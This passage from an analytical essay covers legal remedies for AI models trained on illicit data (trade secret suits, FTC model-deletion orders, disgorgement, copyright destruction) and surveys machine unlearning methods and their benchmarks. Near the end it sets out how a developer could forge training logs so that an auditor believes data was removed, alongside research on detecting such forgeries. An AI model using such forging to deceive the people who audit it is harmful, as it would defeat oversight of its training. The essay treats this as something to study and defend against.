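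Alexi denies breaking the licence. It argues that Fastcase knew from the start that Alexi was a commercial AI company, and that the research was "internal" because only Alexi's own software searched the database. LawNext's *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026) reports that both sides asked the judge to rule on the contract claims after a hearing on 8 July 2026. Those requests did not cover the trade secret claim. The court has refused to restore Alexi's access to the data while the case continues, but there appears to be no published ruling on whether Alexi did anything wrong, and none against its models.

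Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of hiring eight of its employees as part of a scheme to get its secrets about code and training methods. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI itself obtained or used any of those secrets. One engineer had allegedly copied xAI's source code about a month before he joined OpenAI, but Lin wrote that "mere possession" of a secret is not misappropriation (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she dismissed an amended complaint in June and did not allow another.

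Another engineer, Xuechen Li, never started at OpenAI. xAI quickly obtained an order barring him from working there until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that the order weakened xAI's case against OpenAI because Li never worked there, so OpenAI could hardly have used what he allegedly took.

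Other claimants have failed to show that they had a secret. Foley Hoag's *Litigating Trade Secret Claims Focused on Generative AI* describes a suit by Rebecca Trinidad, who accused OpenAI of taking frameworks for AI development that she had worked out in conversations with ChatGPT. A federal court dismissed her claim in January 2026 because she had shared the frameworks with OpenAI, which had no duty to keep them confidential. In March, when xAI challenged a California law on disclosing training data, another court accepted that training datasets "could" be trade secrets but found that xAI had not shown anything distinctive about its own.

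### What a one-point drop would prove

The owner of stolen records would first need evidence that the developer had used them. Beck Reed Riden suggests *WeRide v. Huang* (2019) as a guide. In that case, a former chief executive allegedly took the source code for a self-driving car to a new company, which demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another former WeRide employee had left. An expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction. Speed is weaker evidence in AI, where many companies release better models every few months. In another case, two programs shared the same bugs. A model that repeated a clerical error found only in the stolen records would be similar evidence.

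Suppose the owner of the 30 billion tokens gets past this stage, and the court orders a test. The developer trains a second model without the records, and it scores 69 on a general exam where the original scored 70. That result alone would be weak evidence of significant benefit, and it might be chance. If scores from repeated training runs on identical data have a standard deviation of half a point, two single runs would show a drop this large about once in 13 comparisons even if the records had no effect. Comparing four models of each kind would reduce that to about once in 400, but it would require training six more models at $10 million each, which is a lot to spend on a dispute over a $100 million model.

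Even if the one-point drop is real, it still has to be assessed in the directive's terms. If the company's models normally gain 12 points a year on this exam, the company gained a head start of about a month from the records. That might justify a short ban or a modest payment, but it would be a poor reason to destroy the model.

A more specific test could show a larger benefit. If the records were insurance claims and the company sold the model to insurers, a fall from 80 to 60 on handling claims without the records would be strong evidence that the model's functioning benefited significantly. The cost of a licence also matters. If licensing the records would have cost $5 million, the company avoided an expense equal to half its training bill. It could reply that it would have gone without the records rather than pay for them, and the one-point drop would make that believable. The company's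 own documents might show whether that is true, since developers test whether a source is useful before they train on it, as Meta did with Library Genesis.

The claim becomes much harder to prove if the records came from many businesses. If they came equally from 1,000 owners, each owner's share would be 30 million tokens, or two in every million that the model trained on. No single owner could plausibly show that its records measurably changed the model's score on a general exam. The directive's definition refers to "trade secrets" in the plural, so the owners could argue that a court should measure the benefit of all the stolen records together. Otherwise a developer could reduce its legal risk by stealing a little from many firms instead of a lot from one.

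## Orders to delete models and to give up profits

When an American company has trained a model on illicit data, a court or agency can try to take away the benefit by ordering the company to destroy the model or hand over its profits. Destruction is a much newer remedy, which the FTC introduced in 2019. Officials often call it "algorithmic disgorgement", although ordinary disgorgement transfers money and destroys nothing.

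### What a deletion order requires

The FTC's final order against Cambridge Analytica gave the company ten days to delete the data it had collected through a Facebook app. The company also had to destroy anything it had made with that data, expressly including "algorithms or equations". By the same deadline, it had to name, under penalty of perjury, everyone it had shared the data with. The FTC also settled with the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, under orders that required them to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

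The order applied even if the model came only "in part" from the data, so it was enough that the data had been used to make the model. The FTC does not have to show that a model memorised anybody's details or would have worked less well without them.

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) counts at least nine later FTC settlements with a similar requirement. The table shows the first order and four of the later ones.

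| Company | What the FTC objected to | Models the company had to delete | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Deceiving Facebook users about what it collected | Any that originated in whole or in part from the data | Decision the company did not oppose |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition | Any developed in whole or in part with users' biometric information | Settlement |
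| WW International (2022) | Collecting children's data without proper parental consent | Any developed in whole or in part with children's data from its Kurbo app | Settlement |
| Ring (2023) | Giving staff and contractors free access to customers' home videos | Any developed in whole or in part by reviewing and annotating the videos, unless deletion was technically infeasible | Settlement |
| Rite Aid (2024) | Using error-prone face recognition on shoppers | Any derived in whole or in part from shoppers' photos and videos | Settlement |

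Read literally, some of these orders required companies to destroy models trained on data they could keep. WW had to delete the information of children whose parents had not consented by the deadline, but it had to destroy any model developed with information from children who used the app. It would therefore have had to destroy the models even if every parent had consented and it had kept all the data. Everalbum's order similarly let the company keep the face data of users who gave express consent, but required it to destroy models developed with data from any of the app's users.

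The Rite Aid order went further in another way, because the FTC did not accuse the pharmacy chain of obtaining any images illegally. Rite Aid had bought face recognition systems from two vendors to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC said that it had failed to test them or train its staff properly. In one incident, the system matched a Black woman with an image labelled "a white lady with blonde hair". The order covered whatever anyone had derived from the images that Rite Aid collected while running the systems, but not the vendors' software as such. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them and any models built from them. Lee points out that those companies were not parties to the settlement, so it is unclear what would have happened if they had refused.

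The FTC has not ordered model deletion every time it could have. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping recordings of children talking to its Alexa assistant and using them to improve voice recognition. Amazon could not use recordings to train new models once the law required it to delete those recordings, but it kept the models it had already trained, as Wilf-Townsend notes.

### The FTC's untested authority

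None of these companies contested model deletion in court. Cambridge Analytica had shut down more than a year before the FTC filed its complaint, and the others settled. A judge who signs a settlement filed in federal court gives it the force of law, but does not have to decide whether the FTC could have won the same terms at trial. When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on the remedy.

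Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices but gives little detail about remedies. Section 13(b) lets the agency ask a federal court for a permanent injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) does not let the agency recover money a wrongdoer has already gained. Wilf-Townsend argues that the ruling does not affect model deletion, because deletion takes no money from the wrongdoer and prevents future use of the model.

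He is probably right, but FTC officials have justified deletion as a way to strip companies of what they gained by breaking the law. A company that refused to settle could quote them to argue that deletion is another form of the backward-looking relief that the Supreme Court denied the FTC in *AMG*.

Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, based orders to delete models on the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to a violation. A judge could therefore ask whether destroying a whole model is reasonably tailored to a violation involving 0.2% of its training text.

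### OkCupid and Clarifai

In March 2026 the FTC settled a case that looked well suited to a deletion order. In 2014 the dating service OkCupid gave an AI company access to nearly 3 million user photos, along with location and other information, although its privacy policy ruled this out. OkCupid's founders had invested in the company, and the FTC alleged that OkCupid placed no contractual limits on how the company could use the data. Reuters' *AI company deleted OkCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) identifies the recipient as Clarifai, which used the photos to train face recognition models.

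The settlement permanently bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their privacy practices. The terms announced by the FTC do not require anyone to delete data or models. They also omit the compliance programme and notices to users that many earlier privacy settlements required, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026). Clarifai was not a party, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

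Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. The certificate suggests the agency had asked about the photos, but no public order compelled the deletion, so it appears to have been voluntary. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. If they were trained soon after 2014, they were probably worth little by 2026. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from the deleted ones still exist.

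The Rite Aid settlement required the company to ask recipients of its data to delete their models, and the FTC could have sought the same commitment from OkCupid. The OkCupid case alone is weak evidence that the agency has abandoned this remedy, but it was the FTC's first privacy action under Section 5 since Andrew Ferguson became chair. Trahan said the agency should never have settled for less than deletion.

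### Whether deletion presupposes taint

An FTC deletion order is a sanction on a company and does not depend on the model itself being unlawful. The duty to destroy the model begins with the order and binds the company the agency sued. If Everalbum had sold a copy of its software to an independent buyer before the order, the order alone would not have obliged the buyer to delete it.

The terms of the orders support this reading. Ring could keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible, which would be an odd exception if possessing the model were itself illegal. Rite Aid had to delete models built from images, though the FTC never said the company had collected those images unlawfully. Amazon kept models trained on recordings, though it should have deleted the recordings. The phrase "in whole or in part" means that a model's history determines whether a company must destroy it, but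 only after the FTC has decided to punish the company in this way.

Lee shows that the remedy has since moved away from the origins of the data. She separates deletion based on how a developer obtained its training data from deletion based on the harm a finished model does. Under the second kind, a court could order a company to destroy a discriminatory model even if all its training data was lawful. A mother who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide asked for deletion on both grounds, alleging that the company had taken his intimate data for training and that its product was dangerous. Some commentators also read the EU's AI Act as permitting deletion because of harm, as it allows authorities to have AI systems withdrawn or recalled.

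Other claimants still base their demands for deletion on the data. In 2022 Texas asked a state court to order Meta to destroy any neural network trained or improved with face data that the company had captured unlawfully in the state. The case settled without that term. Data protection authorities in Europe and South Korea also claim the power to order deletion, and the South Korean authority has used it.

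### Paying over the profits

Ordinary disgorgement has stricter rules about causation. Lee gives the example of an embezzler who invests $100,000 of an employer's money in a property that rises to $150,000. The employer may be able to take the whole property, although it lost only $100,000. But if the profit came partly from other sources, the wrongdoer gives up only the part attributable to the wrong, and the claimant normally has to offer evidence for at least a reasonable estimate of that amount.

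American copyright law makes the claimant's task easier. Under section 504(b) of the Copyright Act, a copyright owner can recover its actual damages and any further profits of the infringer that are attributable to the infringement. To establish those profits, the owner must prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer must then prove its deductible expenses and how much of the profit came from anything other than the copyrighted work.

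Courts call this division apportionment. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), a studio had copied parts of a play for the film *Letty Lynton*. The trial judge awarded the playwrights all of the film's net profits, about $588,000. The appeals court reduced the award to 20% of the profits because much of the money came from the actors, the direction and the studio's own work, and the Supreme Court upheld the reduction. Expert witnesses had put the play's share at 5% to 12%, but the appeals court chose a higher figure so that any error would not favour the studio.

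The revenue must also have a reasonable connection to the infringement. In *Davis v. The Gap* (2001), a clothing advertisement showed a designer's eyewear without his permission, and a federal appeals court did not let him base his claim on the parent company's total revenue. In the worked example, the owners of the pirated books would therefore start from only the revenue the company earned from this model.

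If the company sold the model for $100 million and a court divided the price in proportion to training tokens, the books' 0.2% share would be $200,000, or about 67 cents a book. If the court first deducted the $10 million training cost, the share would fall to $180,000. A deletion order before the sale would have destroyed the whole $100 million asset, 500 times the $200,000, although the company might recover some of that loss by training a replacement on its remaining data.

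The company would have to prove that other data and its engineers' work earned the remaining 99.8%. Researchers can seldom measure how much particular data influenced a large model, so the uncertainty would count against the company, and a court that followed *Sheldon* might well award a larger share of the profit than the company estimated. The company could also argue that if the training was fair use and only the download infringed, little of the model's profit was attributable to the infringement.

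Owners who registered their books in time would rarely want a profit award of 67 cents, because they could instead choose statutory damages, which start at $750. Profit awards matter more to owners who registered too late for statutory damages, as many of the owners in the example probably did.

### Why token share is a poor measure

A court can calculate token share from a list of the training data, but tokens differ greatly in value. The problem is clearest when a company fine-tunes a general model for one trade. If it trained the general model on lawful text and then fine-tuned it on a small set of illicitly obtained confidential medical records to build a diagnostic tool, the records might be a tiny fraction of the tokens but account for most of what hospitals pay for.

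Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Shakespeare, whose complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. A model trained without these works might quote the plays less well, but it would probably write computer code just as well. He claims only that the plays cannot account for much of what customers buy, not that the model's value falls in proportion to the missing tokens.

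Overlap between sources is harder to deal with. Suppose the company had taken similar novels from two pirate libraries. The model would be worth $95 million with neither library and $100 million with either or both. A court that tested the libraries separately would find that each contributed nothing, because removing only one would not change the model's value, even though together they added $5 million.

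Some researchers use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide such a gain. It averages what a dataset adds over every order in which the developer could have added the datasets. With two libraries there are two orders, so in millions of dollars:

A's share = ½ × (100 − 95) + ½ × (100 − 100) = 2.5

B's share is the same, and the two shares add up to the $5 million. The method requires valuing the model under every combination of datasets, which means four models for two datasets and 1,024 for ten. Nobody would train that many large models for a lawsuit. A court would probably have to make do with a few tests, the developer's internal records and a rough estimate, as the judges did in *Sheldon*.

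### Destroying copies and the articles that make them

Section 503(b) of the Copyright Act also lets a court order "the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies at the end of a case, along with the plates, film negatives and "other articles" that could be used to reproduce them. The *New York Times* relied on this section in its 2023 suit against OpenAI to ask for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles.

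The section could apply to a model in two ways. If a court accepts that the weights contain a novel, and fair use does not excuse the copying, the model is an infringing copy. If a user can get the model to write out the novel, the weights are arguably an article for making copies, even if a judge doubts that they contain it. Both arguments depend on memorisation, so in the worked example they might be available only to the owners of the 300 memorised novels.

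Section 503(b) is closer to taint than the FTC's orders are, because it depends on what the model is or can do. But the statute lets judges decide whether to order destruction. A language model that can recite 300 novels also has many lawful uses, unlike a printing plate, which makes copies of one book.

Wilf-Townsend reports that courts make this choice with the same four-part test that they use for permanent injunctions. The Supreme Court set out the test in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case about online sales. A lower court had held that an injunction should normally follow once a patent owner proves infringement. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and noted that it had also refused to make injunctions automatic in copyright cases. A claimant has to show that:

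- it has suffered an irreparable injury
- money would not adequately compensate for that injury
- the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction
- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

Justice Anthony Kennedy added, for himself and three other justices, that money may be enough when an invention is a small component of a product and its owner wants an injunction mainly as a bargaining tool. His reasoning fits a novelist whose book is one of 300,000 in the training data. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for three justices, was more favorable to owners. He pointed out that courts had long granted injunctions in most patent cases because money seldom makes up for losing the right to exclude others.

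An author whose novel the model can reproduce would have a better case on the first two points. The case would be stronger still if the developer had published the weights, because later payments could not stop strangers from extracting the text. If only the developer ran the model, a judge might order the developer to block the novel from the outputs instead of deleting the model. Even the Munich court that found six songs in Suno's weights let the company choose how to comply. The judge who approved the Anthropic settlement did not have to apply the American test, because the agreement did not cover deletion of the models.

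### The case for a harsh remedy

Supporters of deletion argue mainly that it is a deterrent. Slaughter and two co-authors wrote in 2021 that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm built with it. She wanted companies considering illegal collection to decide it was "not worth it." Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described deletion as a way to reverse the incentive to collect as much information as possible.

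Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this. A company usually takes data to use it, so if it has to delete only the data, it keeps most of what it wanted. It can also use the old model to help train the next one. Deleting the model spares an agency from putting a price on lost privacy, which American courts often struggle to do. It can also stop continuing harm, for instance when a model reveals private details or makes unwelcome guesses about people's health.

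The FTC also has few other ways to take money from a company in a case like OkCupid's. It has no authority to impose penalties for the violations alleged there, and after *AMG* it cannot use section 13(b) to recover past profits. Some evidence suggests that companies paid attention to deletion. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* quotes law firms that reacted to Slaughter's remarks. One advised AI developers to consider telling people properly how they process data.

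Deterrence can justify a penalty larger than the gain, because regulators don't catch everyone. If a company gains $200,000 from pirated books and has a one in ten chance of being caught, a penalty of $2 million cancels the expected gain. Losing a $100 million model would be the right penalty only if regulators caught about one offender in 500. If the gain is instead the $3 million the company saved by not buying the books at $10 each, deletion would be the right penalty if they caught about one in 33, which is more plausible for a practice that leaves so little trace.

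### Wilf-Townsend's proposed limits

Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC's wording has no upper limit and, taken literally, could require OpenAI to destroy its main models over one unlawfully used 500-word blog post. He thinks the orders against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum were defensible, because those companies apparently built specialised tools whose value came largely from the disputed data. But applying the same wording to general models trained on trillions of tokens could discourage useful work and let any claimant threaten a company's existence. In his example, a single author who won a deletion order could demand millions of dollars not to enforce it.

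He proposes that a judge first make a rough estimate of the model's value and of how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion would usually be appropriate. A private claimant who won a deletion order could still sell the company the right to keep the model, so the order need not destroy anything valuable. An agency cannot properly make that bargain, and he advises public enforcers to take extra care.

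If the data contributed only a small part of the value, Wilf-Townsend would ask how culpable the company was and compare the harm of keeping the model with the harm of destroying it. He draws on cases about buildings that extend onto a neighbour's land. Courts often let the building stand and award money if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder made an honest mistake. By analogy, the argument against deletion is strong when a developer unknowingly used a small and unimportant set of unlawful data, retraining would be expensive, and the model is unlikely to do the claimant much further harm. The judge should also consider the interests of others who use the model or suffer from it, and whether filters or further training would be enough.

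Lee finds a similar gap in the remedy by comparing it with American criminal procedure. Courts exclude evidence that the police seized illegally and any further evidence it led them to, known as "the fruit of the poisonous tree". Prosecutors can still use the further evidence if the police also obtained it independently or would inevitably have found it. The FTC's orders have no such exception for a company that would have built much the same model anyway. Lee also warns that modern AI systems combine components from many companies, so deleting one model can hurt businesses that did nothing wrong and barely affect the wrongdoer.

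Under Wilf-Townsend's test, the invented company could argue that the books were a small share of the training text, though the authors could reply that books are worth more than their token count suggests. The company could not claim an honest mistake if it knew it was downloading from a pirate library. A judge would then have good reason to impose a heavy financial penalty, but less reason to order the model destroyed unless it kept reproducing the novels and only deletion would stop it.

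## Whether unlearning removes the data's influence

A court that hesitates to destroy a $100 million model may prefer to have the developer remove the disputed data from it. The Munich court left Suno that option for its six songs, and the EU's trade secrets directive lets judges spare goods whose infringing quality can be removed. The usual technical proposal is unlearning, changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen data. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), experts have promoted unlearning since about 2016 as a way to respect the GDPR's right to erasure. Without it, a single person's request might require a company to delete or rebuild a whole model.

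### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning is exact if the result is equivalent to retraining without the data. A developer achieves this by keeping the disputed data out of every calculation that produces the new weights. In approximate unlearning, the developer adjusts the finished weights to resemble those of a retrained model, which takes much less computation than exact unlearning.

The strictest definition of approximate unlearning uses probabilities. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models, and so can an unlearning procedure. For every set T of possible models, the definition requires that

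P(unlearning produces a model in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining produces a model in T) + δ

and that the same holds with unlearning and retraining swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. Suppose T contains every model that can recite a certain novel, and retraining without the novel produces such a model once in 1,000 attempts. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.00001, unlearning can produce one at most 1.1 times in 1,000. With ε at 5, the limit is about 148 times in 1,000, so a guarantee with a large ε is worth little.

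Such proofs depend on mathematical assumptions about the model. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers developed nearly all of these methods for older systems, such as image classifiers, and that they do not transfer directly to generative AI. Most unlearning methods for language models therefore have no guarantee, so researchers can only test the results.

### Retraining one part of the system

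*Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced the best-known exact method, SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training data into shards, with each document in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. It feeds each model its shard in slices and saves the weights before adding each new slice.
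4. When somebody uses the system, every model gives an answer and a program combines the answers, for instance by a vote.

To remove a document, the developer goes back to the weights saved before that document's slice and retrains one model from there.

Suppose the invented company had divided its 15 trillion tokens into 20 shards of 10 slices each, with 75 billion tokens per slice, and trained on each slice once. If one author's novel were in the seventh slice of a shard, the company would reload the weights it saved after the sixth slice and retrain on that shard's last four slices without the novel. Retraining would cover about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the original training, and would cost about $200,000, compared with $10 million for the original training.

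Removing the whole pirate library would be much harder. If the company had shuffled the 300,000 books evenly through its data, each of the 200 slices would contain about 1,500 of them, so it would have to retrain everything. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists the computation needed to remove data from many shards at once among SISA's limitations. If the company had put all the books in the last slice of one shard, it would have to retrain on only 45 billion tokens, which would cost about $30,000, but a company that foresaw the dispute well enough to do this could have left the books out.

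SISA also has drawbacks even if no one asks for a deletion. Each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and the company has to run 20 models to answer one question. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the combination as an ensemble of weak learners. On complex tasks, developers need to add other techniques to limit the loss of accuracy, according to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024). Developers cannot apply SISA to a model they have already trained in the ordinary way, which rules it out for almost every model now in dispute.

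### Adjusting the finished weights

Gradient ascent is the simplest approximate method. It reverses ordinary training by shifting the weights in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting the texts the developer wants to remove, which researchers call the forget set. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on a retain set of texts whose effects they want to keep. This combination, called gradient difference, minimises

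(error on the retain set) − (error on the forget set)

The error on the forget set has no upper limit, so the program can keep lowering this total by making the model worse and worse at those texts. This can damage the model's general abilities, because the same weights also handle other text.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is meant to reduce that damage. It treats a passage from the forget set as an answer the model should avoid, and it compares the passage's current probability with its probability under the original model. If r is the first divided by the second, NPO minimises

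(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting the developer chooses. At the start r is 1, and NPO pushes the passage's probability down exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. The push then weakens. With β at 0.1, it falls to about 18% of its initial strength once the passage is ten billion times less probable than before. That sounds extreme, but for a passage of 50 tokens it means only that each token is about 63% as probable as it was.

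### Subtracting the effect of the data

Both of these methods use only the final model. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, proposed a method called Model State Arithmetic, which also uses a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the developer saved earlier in training. The developer takes a checkpoint from before the model saw the disputed data, trains it briefly on that data and records how each weight changes. It then subtracts a multiple of this change from the final model:

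new weights = final weights − α × (checkpoint after training on the data − checkpoint before)

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the checkpoint and 0.53 after training on the disputed books. In the final model, it is 0.80. With α at 1, the developer subtracts the 0.03 difference from 0.80 to get 0.77. The developer can also add back a similar change calculated from the retain set.

Rezaei and colleagues argue that an early checkpoint gives a cleaner estimate because the final model has already been trained on the data. In their tests, checkpoints saved hundreds of billions of tokens before the disputed data still worked well, although much older ones did worse on some measures. This helps a company that added a disputed collection late in training. But if the company mixed pirated books into its data from the start, it has no useful checkpoint that predates them.

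### How well the methods work

To test unlearning, researchers need a comparison model trained in the same way but without the forget set (the data to be unlearned). They usually fine-tune an existing model on a small collection of texts, so that they only have to repeat the fine-tuning to get this comparison model. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of facts about 200 fictional authors, so a model cannot have learned about them elsewhere.

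Rezaei and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on all 200 authors and then tried to remove 20 of them. They used another language model to judge whether each answer was closest to the original fact, the clean model's answer or one of several wrong answers.

| Model | Original fact gone | Answer closest to the clean model's | Other authors remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
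| Before unlearning | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Gradient difference | 45% | 23% | 83% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| Model State Arithmetic | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes text from the forget set. It did best at removing facts while preserving the model's other knowledge, but its models often refused to answer questions about the removed authors. A model never trained on the forget set would have made up an answer, so a refusal can reveal that the author was in the training data.

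The middle column reports a strict test for the same reason. Two clean models might invent different answers about the same fictional author, so even perfect unlearning might not score 100%. But the methods also left many of the original facts in place, which is harder to attribute to the test's strictness.

A second benchmark, MUSE-Books, is closer to the legal disputes. Rezaei and colleagues trained the model on 29 books and then tried to remove four. NPO reduced the overlap between the model's continuations and the original text from 0.49 to 0.15, slightly below the clean model's 0.17. But the unlearned model still scored 1.00 on a membership inference test, the same as before unlearning, while the clean model scored 0.45. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities could therefore still tell that it had trained on the four books, even though it no longer reproduced their text more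 than the clean model did.

Model State Arithmetic did much better. Its overlap score was 0.16 and its membership score was 0.37. On questions about the other 25 books, it scored 0.65, compared with 0.67 for the clean model. Gradient difference scored only 0.45 on those questions, so the model had lost much of its knowledge of the other books when the four were removed.

Model State Arithmetic succeeded most clearly in another test. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on false information about well-known people and things, which cut its accuracy on 1,051 questions about them from 64.8% to 44.3%. Model State Arithmetic restored accuracy to 64.0%. NPO raised it only to 48.5%, and gradient difference lowered it further, to 26.1%. In all these tests, however, the disputed texts came late in the model's training, so the results are weak evidence of how well these methods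 would remove books that a developer mixed through trillions of tokens.

Unlearning one version of a work may also leave others untouched. *Erase Persona, Forget Lore* (Kwon, Yun and Kim, 2026) presents a benchmark for models that process both pictures and text, using 20 invented characters and logos. The benchmark includes new pictures of a removed character, such as a T-shirt print or an action figure, to check whether the model has forgotten the character or only the original images. It separately measures how thorough the removal is, which copyright owners care about, and how well the model still works, which developers care about.

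### What is left after the words are gone

European copyright can protect elements beyond exact wording, such as a detailed plot or a distinctive character. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning removes these elements too. They trained a small Llama model on about 500 pairs of questions and passages from Dutch literature published before 1900, which they had translated into modern Dutch and English. They then used NPO to make the model unlearn about 130 of the pairs. A second language model rated from 0 to 1 how closely the outputs resembled the originals.

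Before unlearning, the model reproduced almost every passage. Afterwards it reproduced none of the removed passages exactly, and its scores for writing style and narrative voice fell from nearly 1 to between 0.25 and 0.35. The original Llama model, without this extra training, averaged 0.18 for style in English and 0.08 in Dutch. Some outputs still closely resembled a removed work in their characters or fictional world.

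The gap between the unlearned model and the original may come partly from the test. Scharrenberg and Sun gave the original model general descriptions of scenes, but gave the unlearned model questions from the training set, which mention particular characters and events. A model could score higher because its prompt contained more of the story. Lawyers have also not checked whether the scores match what a court would call infringement, and copyright does not protect a general style of writing. The close matches are better evidence of a remaining problem than the average scores.

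The damage to other works is easier to see. The researchers wanted the English model to keep about 350 pairs, but its rate of exact reproduction on these fell from 100% to 55%. A developer might welcome this loss because it reduces copying, but it shows that NPO changed far more than its target.

### Why forgotten abilities return

Unlearning can also hide an ability without removing it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) tested this under ideal conditions. The researchers trained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. By the standard of most unlearning tests, the bilingual model had completely forgotten Korean.

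The researchers next trained both models on Korean text. The formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster, so its weights must have kept something useful for Korean that did not show in its outputs. The same happened in an experiment with multiplication and division. The comparison with a clean model is essential because almost any model can learn Korean, or a novel, if trained on enough of the text.

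Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory, and this process, called quantisation, can also undo unlearning. Approximate unlearning may change each weight so little that rounding cancels much of the change and brings back text that unlearning seemed to have removed. This matters most for published weights, since anyone can round them or train them further.

Lee and colleagues found that distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, is a promising remedy. They applied an ordinary unlearning method to the bilingual model, then trained a new model with random initial weights on the unlearned model's outputs. The new model kept the wanted abilities but relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model had. In some tests it was nearly as slow as a model never trained on Korean.

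This requires training a whole new model, so the researchers also tried partly overwriting the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then repairing the damage by distillation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% of the computing power that retraining would. On the invented company's $10 million training bill, that would save $2–4 million.

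The main experiments used models with about 100 million parameters and removed a whole language or type of arithmetic. A company that wants to remove 300 pirated novels has a different problem, because it wants to keep the model's ability to write novels. Distillation might defeat a claim that the new weights contain copies of the books, but the new model would probably keep any general improvement in writing that came from training on them.

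### The same weights from different data

A developer that says it has removed the disputed data also has to prove it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that nobody can prove this from the weights alone, because training with or without particular data can sometimes produce the same weights.

At each step of training, a program averages the adjustments suggested by all the examples in a batch. Two batches with entirely different examples can have almost the same average, just as two different groups of people can have the same average height. The larger the batches, the likelier this becomes. If the adjustments suggested by single examples have variance σ², the average over a batch of b examples has variance σ²/b, and the probability that it differs from the overall mean by at least ε is at most

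σ² / (b × ε²)

Here ε is a distance between adjustments and is unrelated to the ε in the definition of approximate unlearning. If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, the limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000, so two large batches will usually produce nearly the same adjustment.

A dishonest developer could exploit this by forging its training records. Suppose an auditor asks for a log of the weights and the batch of data at every step, and repeats some of the steps to check them. In the log, the developer replaces each batch that contained the disputed data with a clean batch that gives nearly the same adjustment, and leaves the weights unchanged. The log now appears to show that the developer trained the same model without the disputed data.

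Thudi and colleagues tried forging training steps on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps differed from the real ones by only about one part in a million, measured by the distance between weights. They concluded that the only claim about unlearning an auditor can check is that the developer followed a particular procedure.

Later work suggests that forging is harder in practice. Repeating a training step on different hardware produces tiny rounding differences, so an auditor has to tolerate some error. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing forgeries produced much larger errors, often by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor who knew the normal error could detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that batches suitable for forging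 are extremely rare in ordinary data, so a forger would need highly unusual examples. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show it had carried out unlearning correctly without revealing its data, and includes defences against two known kinds of forgery.

These replies make training logs more trustworthy, but they don't help a developer that offers only its weights as evidence. How much a developer needs logs depends on the legal rule. The FTC's deletion orders depend on how a company developed its model, so the company would need reliable records. A rule about copies depends on what the weights contain now, and testers can look for a memorised novel without knowing how it got there, though the weights may also contain text that their tests fail to extract.

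### Removing data and blocking outputs

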